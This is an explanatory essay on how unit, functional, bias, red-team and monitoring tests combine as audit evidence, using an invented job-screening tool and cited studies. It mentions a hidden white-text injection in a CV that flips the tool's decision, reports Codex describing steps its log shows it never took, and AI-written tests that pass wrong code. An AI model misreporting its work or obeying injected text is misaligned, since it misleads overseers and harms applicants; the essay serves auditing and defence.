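# How Different Kinds of Tests Combine as Audit Evidence for AI Systems

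## What counts as evidence in an AI audit

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or a contract, and the conclusion may be for a regulator, a customer or the company itself. Audit evidence is all the information auditors use to reach that conclusion, including test results, logs, documents, interviews and source code. Much of this evidence comes from tests, and different kinds of test reveal different things and go wrong in different ways.

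### The screening tool

This example illustrates the terms, and the company, the tool and all figures about them are invented. A logistics company receives 20,000 job applications a year and uses a screening tool for the first round. Code converts each applicant's file to text and removes the name. A language model rented from an outside supplier compares the text with the job description and marks the application "interview" or "decline". More code logs the decision. Recruiters read the applications marked "interview", but nobody routinely reads the rest.

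The auditor examines the whole AI system, which includes the language model and the code, data, settings and people around it. For example, if the file reader drops the second page of every scanned CV, the company will turn away good applicants even if the model judges the pages it receives well.

Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model becomes part of a "system" once a company builds it into a product. But many checks cover only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. Aircraft certifiers follow a stricter rule that a fault arising at the level of the whole system needs a test at that level. Davis and colleagues present this rule as an example for AI to follow.

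### Tests, evaluations, audits and assurance

A test runs all or part of a system under stated conditions and records what happens. An evaluation compares that record with a criterion. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates both from the decision to put a system into use, which usually rests with someone outside the test team and also depends on need, cost and schedule.

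An audit covers more than a test or an evaluation. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes it as judging whether the evidence is good enough for the stated purpose and stating the limits of that judgement. For example, running 1,000 past applications through a screening tool and recording the decisions is a test. Finding that 4% of the decisions were wrong, against a limit of 5%, is an evaluation. The auditor asks where the 1,000 applications came from, who decided which decisions were wrong and whether the tool has changed since, and then reports a conclusion.

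Assurance is the broader work of giving people good grounds for confidence in a system over its whole life, though usage of the term varies. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow the term from accounting, where an audit checks whether a company's statements match what it did, and assurance also covers the processes behind the records. They describe AI audits as mostly examining outcomes after release, while assurance starts at the design stage and includes audits as a large part. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) focuses more on who does the work, and suggests that a product team checking its own product is doing "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than auditing.

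### Claims, oracles and assurance cases

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system that someone offers evidence for. The logistics company's main claim is that **the screening tool is fit for first-round screening at this one employer until the model or its use changes**. The claim has an end date because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, a change in the software, its configuration or its surroundings can invalidate a claim that earlier tests supported. "Fit" is too vague to test, so the company has to break the claim down into narrower ones with a pass mark, for example that the tool declines no more than 5% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would have interviewed.

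Checking that narrower claim requires an oracle, a way of determining what the right output would have been. The tester can easily create one for the code that removes names by writing down beforehand what the text should look like without the name. The decision to interview someone has no such answer sheet. The company might ask three recruiters to read each application and take the majority view, but recruiters tire, disagree and share prejudices. Zhao therefore distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred, since an oracle can miss real failures and mark acceptable outputs as wrong.

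An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. People call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. The people who write one usually split the main claim into smaller ones that tests can address. The argument deserves the most suspicion, because the logistics company could provide a clear claim and many test results without explaining why results on last spring's applications should hold for next winter's. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues concluded that the argument is the weakest part for AI agents, which choose their own steps and tools and may behave differently in use than under test.

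### Quantity, relevance and reliability

Financial auditors follow written rules about evidence. These rules were designed for company accounts, but most of the reasoning carries over to AI. In the United States, the main standard is *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use the international standard ISA 500. Its Irish edition is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023).

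The IAASB, the board that writes the international auditing standards, is revising ISA 500. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) includes a new definition of audit evidence for digital settings. Comments are due by December 15, 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text.

Under both current standards, auditors weigh evidence by its quantity, relevance and reliability, and they must consider information that contradicts management's claims as well as information that supports them.

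The quantity of evidence an auditor needs, which the standards discuss as "sufficiency," increases with the risk and decreases as the quality of the evidence improves. If the screening tool gets one application in ten wrong, a random sample of 10 applications will contain no errors about 35% of the time, and a random sample of 30 about 4% of the time. An error-free sample of 10 is therefore weak evidence, and an error-free sample of 30 is a good deal stronger. But PCAOB states plainly that more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. If one careless recruiter supplied all the answers the tool is checked against, another thousand answers from that recruiter will not help.

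Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the particular claim. IAASA gives the example of a company's unpaid bills. An auditor who suspects that the company has recorded too many can check the recorded ones, but an auditor who suspects that it has left some out has to look at later payments and suppliers' statements instead. The same applies to the screening tool. Reading the applications marked "interview" can reveal weak candidates whom the tool let through, but finding strong candidates whom it turned away requires reading the rejected applications.

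Reliability is how far an auditor can trust the information. It tends to be higher when the information comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when the company has good controls over its own records. An error rate on a supplier's sales slide is weaker evidence than the same error rate from a test that the auditor ran on applications the supplier had never seen, which is one reason auditors' access and independence matter. IAASA adds that these rules of thumb have important exceptions, such as an independent source that does not know the subject.

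Financial statements mostly describe a period that has ended, but the claim about the screening tool covers future applications, so its evidence also has to support a prediction.

### Five kinds of test

A unit test checks one small piece of code against an exact expected result. A functional test checks whether the whole system does its task on inputs the tester has chosen or sampled. A bias test compares outcomes or errors between groups of people, or between inputs that differ only in a group trait such as sex. In a red-team test, people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail. Monitoring means collecting and reviewing data on the system in use after release. It is a test only in a loose sense, since no tester sets the inputs.

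| Kind of test | What the tester observes | Who chooses the inputs | What serves as oracle | When it runs | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | The output of one piece of code, such as the name remover | The programmer | An exact expected result | At every change to the code | The piece works on these inputs | The piece has a fault, or the expected result was wrong |
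| Functional test | The whole tool's decisions on applications | The tester, by sampling or by hand | Recruiters' judgements or a written rule | Before release and after changes | With a random sample: the error rate is probably below some limit. With hand-picked cases: these cases came out right | The error rate is too high, or the tool gets a particular case wrong |
| Bias test | Differences in decisions or errors between groups, or within matched pairs | The tester | Equal treatment as the yardstick; recruiters' judgements as well if errors are at issue | Before release and at intervals afterwards | No difference large enough for this test to detect, on this measure and for these groups | A difference that needs an explanation |
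| Red-team test | The tool's response to attempts to break it | The red team, which adapts as it goes | A rule for what counts as a failure, or the red team's judgement | Before release and after major changes | This team found nothing with the time and access it had | The failure can happen; how often is unknown |
| Monitoring | Real applications, decisions and later outcomes | Applicants, by applying | Complaints, recruiters' corrections, the record of people hired; often late or missing | Continuously after release | No alarm in the data that the company collects | Something has gone wrong in real use, or the applications have changed |

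### Estimating and searching

Some tests estimate how often a failure happens, while others look for any case of it. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call the second kind "debug testing", in which the tester tries inputs that seem likely to break the program so that programmers can repair it. In "operational testing", the first kind, the tester runs the program on the mix of inputs it will meet in use and waits for failures. Zhao compares the two with driving lessons and the driving exam. An instructor makes the learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres, so mistakes made in lessons are a poor basis for estimating the learner's accident rate.

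The number of faults a search finds is a poor guide to how often users will encounter one. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

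For an estimate, the mix of inputs matters as much as the system. In its simplest form the failure rate is a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

failure rate = Σ P(*x*) × F(*x*)

P(*x*) is the probability that input *x* occurs in real use, and F(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 otherwise. Suppose the screening tool misjudges 10% of scanned applications and 1% of all others. At an employer where 5% of applications are scans, the error rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.45%. Where 40% are scans, the same tool has an error rate of 4.6%, which is why the company's claim covers only one employer.

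Accountants make the same distinction. An auditor may pick out the suspicious invoices and examine only those, but the PCAOB does not let the auditor project the result onto the rest. That requires a proper sample. For an AI system, the sample must resemble real use, the oracle must be accurate, and the cases must be roughly independent of one another. Two thousand applications that follow the same ten templates contain far less information than two thousand unrelated ones.

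Even a good sample with no failures supports only limited conclusions, as Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a system fails on 1% of inputs, a tester needs 299 independent trials to bring the chance of seeing no failure below 5%. If it fails on 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean run of 520 prompts favors one system over another that fails twice as often. When the failure rates are 0.5% and 1%, the clean run is about 14 times as likely with the better system, which is strong evidence. When they are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only about 1.3 times as likely, which is very weak evidence.

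When testers search for faults, one success can be enough to disprove a claim. If a red team hides a line of white text in a CV and the tool changes its mark from "decline" to "interview", the claim that applicants cannot manipulate the tool is false, however rare the trick is. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, because faults often escape red teams, especially those with little access or few resources.

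Unit tests and red-team tests are normally searches for failures. Functional tests and bias tests can be either searches or representative samples, so an auditor has to find out how the tester picked the inputs before using any percentage from them. Monitoring should be the best source of failure rates because it uses the real mix of inputs, but it can only count failures that leave a trace. It may miss a good applicant whom the tool wrongly declined, for example, if the applicant never complains.

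One test can serve both purposes if the tester plans for it. At the employer where scans make up 5% of applications, a tester might run 500 scans and 500 other applications to include many hard cases. With the error rates above, about 55 of the 1,000 decisions would be wrong, or 5.5%. Weighting the results by each group's true share, 5% for scans and 95% for the others, brings the estimate back to 1.45%. A red team that invents new attacks as it goes has no such weights to apply. If 12 of its 400 attempts succeed, the 3% success rate describes only those attempts and doesn't give an error rate for ordinary applicants.

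## Unit tests of the code around the model

Unit tests suit the ordinary code around the screening tool's model, such as code that removes names or interprets the model's replies.

### How a unit test works

A test of the name remover has three steps, which programmers call arrange, act and assert. The tester first prepares an input, such as the name "Maria Oliveira" from the application form and the text "Maria Oliveira, warehouse supervisor". The test then runs the name remover on that input. Finally, it compares the output with "[NAME], warehouse supervisor", which the tester wrote down beforehand. If any character differs, the test fails. The test takes a fraction of a second, so a company can run thousands of unit tests every time a programmer changes the code.

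The method works because the name remover follows a rule, so the tester can work out the right output for any input. The rule is to replace the applicant's name wherever it appears, in capitals or not. The language model has no such line-by-line specification. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, none of which is an instruction about how much experience earns an interview. Its reply to the same application can also change from one run to the next, so a test that required one exact reply would fail on many good ones. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that replies can vary even when developers turn down the model's randomness setting.

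Testers can still check the code that handles the model's reply by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns a fixed text. Suppose the code marks an application "interview" whenever that word appears in the reply. If the stand-in returns "Decline: too little experience to interview", the code will wrongly mark the application "interview" every time the test runs. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends stand-ins because they make tests of an AI agent's code repeatable. However, a test like this reveals the bug only if the tester thinks of such a reply.

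Developers mostly test the parts of an AI system whose correct output can be specified exactly. Hasan and colleagues sampled tests from 39 frameworks for building AI agents and 439 applications built with them. More than 70% of the testing effort went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows, less than 5% to the part where the model plans, and about 1% to prompts, the written instructions given to the model. So little testing of prompts should worry an auditor. If someone at the logistics company rewrites the prompt to stress recent experience, every unit test will still pass, but the tool may start declining people who took time off to raise children.

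### Coverage and mutation score

A company that reports "all tests passed" may have written very few tests. Two common measures of how much of the code the tests run are

line coverage = lines that the tests run / all lines that can run

branch coverage = outcomes of decisions that the tests reach / all possible outcomes

The name remover might contain a rule such as "if the surname has a hyphen, also remove each half". A single test with the surname Smith-Jones runs both the check and the removal, so line coverage of that code is 100%. Branch coverage is 50%, because no test uses a surname without a hyphen.

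Coverage measures which lines of code the tests ran, but a test can run a line without checking its result. A test that only checks whether the name remover returned some text could run every line of it and still pass even if it removed no names. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that developers' tests run at least 80% of a program's statements, but warns that very high coverage "guarantees little".

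Mutation testing is a more demanding check. A program makes small damaging edits to the code, one at a time, such as turning "less than" into "greater than" or changing a number by one. It then reruns the tests on each damaged version. If a test fails, crashes or hangs, the tests have caught the fault. The mutation score is the share they catch:

mutation score = |*K*| / |*V*|

*V* is the set of inserted faults that leave the program able to run, and *K* is the subset that the tests catch.

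### The name remover's 71%

In this invented example, the logistics company has 40 unit tests for its name remover. All 40 pass, and they run 88% of the remover's lines of code. A mutation tool inserts 100 faults, and the tests catch 71, for a mutation score of 71%.

The auditor then looks at the 29 faults that survived. Twelve are in code for accented names, which no test runs. Another 11 are in code that the tests do run, but the tests still pass. One of these makes the name remover replace only the first appearance of the name, which goes undetected because the name appears only once, at the top, in every test application. The last six don't change the program's behavior, so no test could catch them. Programmers call these "equivalent mutants", and an example is deleting a step that a later step repeats. Without them the score is 71 out of 94, or about 76%.

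The auditor may conclude that the name remover works on the 40 tested inputs and that its tests would catch roughly three-quarters of small faults like the inserted ones. The score does not mean that the tool leaves 29% of names in place, or that the code has a 29% chance of being faulty. Correct code with weak tests would also score badly. The auditor should ask the company to add a test in which the name appears three times. This test may reveal a real fault, and even if it passes, it will help catch a mistake that a programmer might make later.

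For comparison, *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' own tests in 50 open-source C++ projects caught 55.9% of inserted faults on average. The name remover's tests are therefore better than many, though scores from different mutation tools are only roughly comparable.

Inserted faults are artificial, so the score is useful only if tests that catch them also tend to catch real mistakes. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues checked this in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), using 1,502 high-priority bugs already repaired at Google. They inserted faults into the lines that each repair touched, both before and after the repair. For 70% of the bugs, the old tests missed at least one inserted fault that the tests added with the repair caught. A programmer who had seen that surviving fault in time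 would have had a good chance of preventing the bug. Measuring coverage would not have revealed the gap, because the old tests already ran that code.

The other 30% of bugs had no such link. Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of them and found that 23 were mistakes that no obvious small edit imitates, such as subtle configuration errors. They concluded that mutation testing helps show whether programmers have implemented a rule correctly, but not whether they chose the right rule. For example, code that perfectly follows the company's rule to remove the name on the application form will still leave in a nickname or a mention of captaining a women's football team.

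They also found that in more than 90% of lines with several inserted faults, the tests caught either all of the faults or none. The name remover's 100 faults therefore provide less information than 100 independent trials would, so the auditor should treat the 71% as rough.

### Tests written by AI

Coding agents now write many unit tests, and on average they do it well. Pasternak and colleagues had three agents write new tests for 240 projects, and the agents' tests beat the human-written ones on both coverage and mutation score, although the lead shrank on larger projects. However, in 75 of 675 runs with one of the agents, the researchers found faulty expected results in the finished tests. Some of these tests treated behaviour as correct even though the agent had recognised it as a mistake. Such a test passes because the code is wrong, and will fail when somebody repairs it.

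Other tests check almost nothing. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes incoming mail. The test uses a case with no new messages, where the function should return 0. The test still passed when the whole function was replaced with a single line that always returns 0.

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes mutation testing as especially important when one agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges whether the tests are good enough. More simply, an auditor can also ask whether the tests' expected results came from the written rule or were copied from the code's output.

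### How well developers test code that depends on the model

The most detailed measurements of unit testing in AI agents come from Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*. They studied ten widely used open-source agents, each with at least 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their main interest was code that depends on what the model returns. A statement *h* belongs to this group if there is some model call *s* whose output affects it, directly or through a chain of other statements:

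model-dependent code = { *h* : *s* → *h* for some model call *s* }

To find this code, the researchers built a tool that marks every model call and follows its output through the program. The tool includes each statement that uses a variable storing the reply, and each statement that runs only when the reply meets some condition. It repeats this until it finds nothing new. In the screening tool, the code that looks for the word "interview" and the code that logs the decision would both be included. The file reader and the name remover would not, because they run before the model does.

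Model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines in the average agent but 32% of the branches, so it had more decisions per line than the rest of the code. The existing tests covered less than half of the model-dependent code.

| Agent | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
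| OpenHands | 54.91% | 53.42% | 41.66% |
| Aider | 53.87% | 48.93% | 35.10% |
| Browser Use | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
| SWE-agent | 44.81% | 44.15% | 24.11% |
| PR-Agent | 27.09% | 25.76% | 16.91% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

On average, the tests missed about two-thirds of the faults inserted into this code. Even in Kimi Code, whose tests run 93% of the lines, 29% of the faults went undetected. Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 decisions in the model-dependent code, half of which the tests never reached. Decisions about recovering from errors were among the least tested, and the tests tried every outcome for only 18% of them. In the screening tool, one such decision is what to do when the model's reply contains neither "interview" nor "decline".

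The researchers attribute Kimi Code's lead to its shared testing tools, which produce realistic model replies and whole sequences of replies. OpenClaw's developers also use many stand-ins but build them case by case, which makes unusual situations harder to set up.

Xiong and colleagues then built a test generator, HarnessTester, which prompts a language model to set up realistic exchanges of this kind. They tried it on 250 past bugs that the agents' own tests had missed, telling it which function or class contained each bug but not what was wrong. It found 43, while the best existing generators found 2. Without its support for realistic exchanges, it found 15. Even the full version missed 207 bugs after being told where to look, so a generator that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no bugs.

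In a separate trial on recent versions of the agents, HarnessTester found 122 bugs, of which 88 were new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones when the researchers wrote their paper. One bug, in the web-browsing agent Browser Use, closely resembles a fault in a name remover. Browser Use is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of its actions. The removal code worked on ordinary text and simple lists but skipped any list inside another list, so secrets stored there stayed in the saved file. The developers have since fixed the bug.

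### Why having a test does not show that a safeguard works

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked at more projects in less depth. They recorded which kinds of test appeared in 157 open-source agent projects:

| Kind of test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Tests of security or safety limits, such as blocked websites | 95 (60.5%) |
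| Evaluations, benchmarks or tests resembling red-teaming | 78 (49.7%) |
| Tests with hostile instructions or other deliberate attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

Attack tests, which belong with red-team testing, are rare. Even among projects where an outside web page or file could influence the agent's later actions, 97.8% had none.

Dai and colleagues counted the tests that exist but did not measure whether the tests or safeguards work, and they point out that a developer can test a permission check without applying it everywhere. In 152 of the 157 projects, an agent had several routes to similar powers, so a safeguard on one route might not cover another. The logistics company could make the same mistake if its website sends every application through the name remover but the code that imports emailed applications skips that step. All 40 unit tests would still pass, while the model would read the names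 of everyone who applied by email.

Dai and colleagues recommend that every high-risk route have a test that fails when someone removes the safeguard. This is mutation testing in which the inserted fault is the loss of a whole safeguard. On a copy of the screening tool, the auditor can switch off name removal for one route at a time and rerun all the tests. If they all still pass, none of them detects missing name removal on that route.

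### The evidence that depends on this code

A regulator may correctly object that unit tests don't measure how the model behaves. Whether the tool turns away good applicants depends largely on the model's assessments, which can be poor even when the code around it is flawless. No number of passing unit tests can show that the tool declines at most 5% of the applicants whom recruiters would have interviewed.

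However, the evidence that does bear on that claim relies on code. If the logging code skips files it cannot open, the log will lack many of the scanned applications, and an error rate calculated from it may be too low. If the permissions code lets any recruiter edit the prompt, last month's test results may describe a tool the company no longer uses. Unit tests can expose both faults with little effort.

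The log can also be the only way to discover that a model's account of its own work is false. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported that it had run a program and inspected its network traffic. The user had never given it access to the tools it would have needed, and the log showed no such steps. Anyone who checks an agent's report against the log is relying on the code that records it.

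Unit tests are worse at catching faults that arise between the code and the model. Chen and colleagues collected 255 bugs that appeared only when the code mishandled a particular model response. In 108 of them, the agent seemed to run normally but gave a wrong result. In one, Codex's code shortened a long conversation into a summary that left out the files the agent had already edited, and the model started over with a new plan. A unit test with a stand-in for the model could guard against that fault once somebody knew about it, but finding it required running a real model on a long task.

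## Functional tests of how well the system does its task

A functional test runs the whole screening tool, with its real language model, on job applications and compares its marks with the correct ones. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), from CDDO, a UK government digital office, recommends such tests alongside an evaluation of the model.

### Building the test set

Before the first run, the tester must settle the requirement, the sample of inputs, the oracle, the scoring rule and the pass mark. In this invented example, the company requires the tool to agree with its recruiters on at least 95% of applications. The tester draws 1,500 applications at random from the 20,000 received last year. Three recruiters read each one without seeing the tool's mark, which might sway them, and their majority view serves as the oracle, or right answer.

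The scoring rule sets how to count awkward cases, such as files the tool can't open. Suppose the tool marks 1,500 applications, 45 of them wrongly, and fails to open another 30. If the tester ignores the unopened files, the error rate is 3.0%. If the tester counts them as errors, it is 75 out of 1,530, or 4.9%. Either rule might be defensible, but a company that chooses after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one that gives the lower error rate.

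Scoring is harder when the output is free text. If the tool also wrote a reason for each decision, the tester might use a second language model to grade the reasons. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI testing bodies, advises checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automated grading can lead testers to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know.

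The company should also write down the pass mark before it sees any results. Suppose an unfit tool has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 14 prompts that don't improve the tool, testing each on a fresh sample, it has about a 51% chance of getting at least one pass. NAAIMES tells evaluators who adjust a test between runs to record what they changed, why, and how the results moved. An auditor should ask for those records, including those for runs the company discarded.

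### Testing without an answer sheet

Three recruiters reading 1,500 applications is expensive, and some tests need much less of their time. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues described several in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a method called CheckList. Developers then judged most language software by its accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a scoring method. CheckList replaces the single figure with a list of behaviours that any competent system should show. It has three kinds of check:

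| Check | Example for the screening tool | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | An applicant for a driving job states that they have no driving licence | "Decline" |
| Invariance | The same CV arrives as a Word file instead of a PDF | The same mark as before |
| Directional expectation | The tester adds a forklift licence that the job asks for | No change from "interview" to "decline" |

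A tester can use a template to generate hundreds of cases for each row. In one of the paper's trials, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. But a checklist covers only the behaviours somebody thought to list, and the share of checks passed does not measure the error rate for real applicants.

Invariance checks, which programmers also call metamorphic tests, can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the tester submits 1,000 applications in two file formats and the two marks differ for 22 of them. The file format doesn't affect whether someone deserves an interview, so one mark in each of those 22 pairs must be wrong. The tester can conclude that at least 22 of the 2,000 marks are errors without asking a recruiter to read any applications.

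The tester should also submit the same file twice, because the model's replies vary. If 15 of 1,000 marks change when the file is identical, the format probably accounts for only about seven of the 22 changes seen between formats. Passing an invariance check is also limited evidence, because a tool that declined everyone would pass every one. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evidence that a system withstands one type of change does not show that it withstands others. For example, stable marks across file formats do not show that the system can handle blurred scans.

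### The error rate and its interval

Return to the 1,500 applications, and suppose the tool opened every file and gave 45 wrong marks. The observed error rate is 3.0%, but another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error, where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of applications:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,500) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

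An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 3.0%, from 2.1% to 3.9%. This approximation treats the uncertainty as symmetrical, which is inaccurate for low rates. Wilson's formula, which many statisticians prefer, gives 2.2% to 4.0%. If testers repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

The whole interval lies below the 5% limit, so the tool passes. If the test had found 6 wrong marks in 200 applications, the observed rate would also be 3.0%, but the interval would run from 1.4% to 6.4%. The company could not then rule out a rate above its limit. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many applications.

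Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) write in *Beyond Point Estimates* that reporting accuracy as a single number, as people usually do, is tolerable in informal comparisons but not when deciding whether a model meets a required standard.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the recruiters' majority view is wrong on 2% of applications, a measured rate of 3.0% could mean a true rate anywhere from 1% to 5%, and a larger sample would not narrow that range.

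### Repeated runs and related applications

The formula for the standard error assumes that each mark adds independent information. Suppose the 1,500 marks came instead from 300 applications, each run five times, and 45 were again wrong. The tool will tend to repeat its mistakes, so five marks on one application tell the tester much less than marks on five applications. A standard correction is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

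Here *m* is the number of marks in each group, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* = 5 and a hypothetical *ρ* of 0.8, the 1,500 marks give about as much information as 357 independent ones. The four extra runs per application therefore add about as much as testing 57 more applications once each. The interval widens to 1.7–5.3%, and the tool no longer passes.

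Applications for the same vacancy can also be related. If all 1,500 were for 30 vacancies, with 50 applicants each, one confusing job description could make many marks wrong at once. Even a within-vacancy correlation (*ρ*) of 0.05 would cut the effective sample size to about 435.

Whether an evaluator needs the wider interval depends on what they want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two meanings of a test score. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions, and its interval is wider because it also allows for the choice of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy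 but not in generalized accuracy. The logistics company wants to know about next year's applicants, so it needs the interval for generalized accuracy.

The NIST researchers also tried a statistical model that estimates how able each language model is and how hard each question is. In its simplest form, with *p* as the probability of a right answer, it is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

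In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, the method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it required more assumptions about the data. It also separated two sources of error that can't be seen in an average. The models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when asked the same question again, but their results varied more from one question to another.

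If the screening tool gets different applications wrong each time it runs, running it three times and taking the majority mark should remove some errors. If it gets the same applications wrong every time, the company will have to change the tool.

### Claims about rare failures

Suppose the tool gets every application in a test right. The observed error rate is zero, and the standard error formula also gives zero, which is plainly too confident. The tester can instead ask how high the true rate *p* could be before a clean run of *n* independent trials became unlikely, meaning a chance of 5% or less:

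(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A run of 300 applications without an error therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below about 1%, in line with Kaur's figure of 299 trials.

Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The logistics company would need a year and a half to collect that many applications. If three recruiters each spent five minutes on every application, they would need 7,500 hours in total. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. The recruiters would also have to be wrong far less than once in 10,000 applications, or their mistakes would obscure the tool's.

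No realistic test that compares the tool's marks with recruiters' judgement can support such a claim. Testing might support a narrower claim, such as that the tool logs exactly one mark for each application. A program can check this, so the company could run 30,000 trials over a weekend.

### What the score measures

The company's test measured the share of all marks that were wrong, but its claim was that the tool declines no more than 5% of the applicants whom recruiters would have interviewed. Suppose the recruiters would have interviewed 300 of the 1,500 applicants, and 30 of the 45 wrong marks were "decline" marks for people in that group. The tool would have declined 10% of them, with an interval of 7.1% to 13.9%, so the claim would be false even though the tool passed the test. At an employer that interviews only 3% of applicants, a program that declined everybody would have the same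 3.0% error rate as this tool.

NAAIMES uses hiring to make a similar point. A business may care most about recall, the share of strong candidates that the tool finds, or about precision, the share of the tool's choices who are strong. Here recall is 90% and precision is about 95%. The choice of measure also affects how many applications the test needs. If the tool had wrongly declined only 9 of the 300 strong applicants, or 3.0%, the upper end of the confidence interval would still be 5.6%. The tester would need about 500 strong applicants to bring it under 5%, which means a random sample of about 2,500 applications. The overall average could also hide a higher error rate for one group of applicants, which bias tests should check.

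Published benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for "construct validity", which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and with a language model. Twenty-nine experts then made the final selection and answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark.

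A review of AI benchmark papers found weaknesses in almost all of them. Although 78% defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 43% took at least some of their questions from earlier benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

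Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics exam, to show how borrowed questions can mislead. The exam forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would therefore not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The review's percentages are approximate. When two experts independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing them at a conference.

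Unlike Bean and colleagues, who read the papers, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and compared the rankings in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If two benchmarks both measure a model's refusal of harmful requests, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other.

Many pairs of safety benchmarks that share the label "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks of abilities had the opposite problem, since rankings agreed about as closely across the "reasoning" and "knowledge" categories as within them. Shared format had about twice the weight of shared concept when both were used to predict how closely two benchmarks agreed.

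The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely reported measure of bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and both errors lower the accuracy score in the same way.

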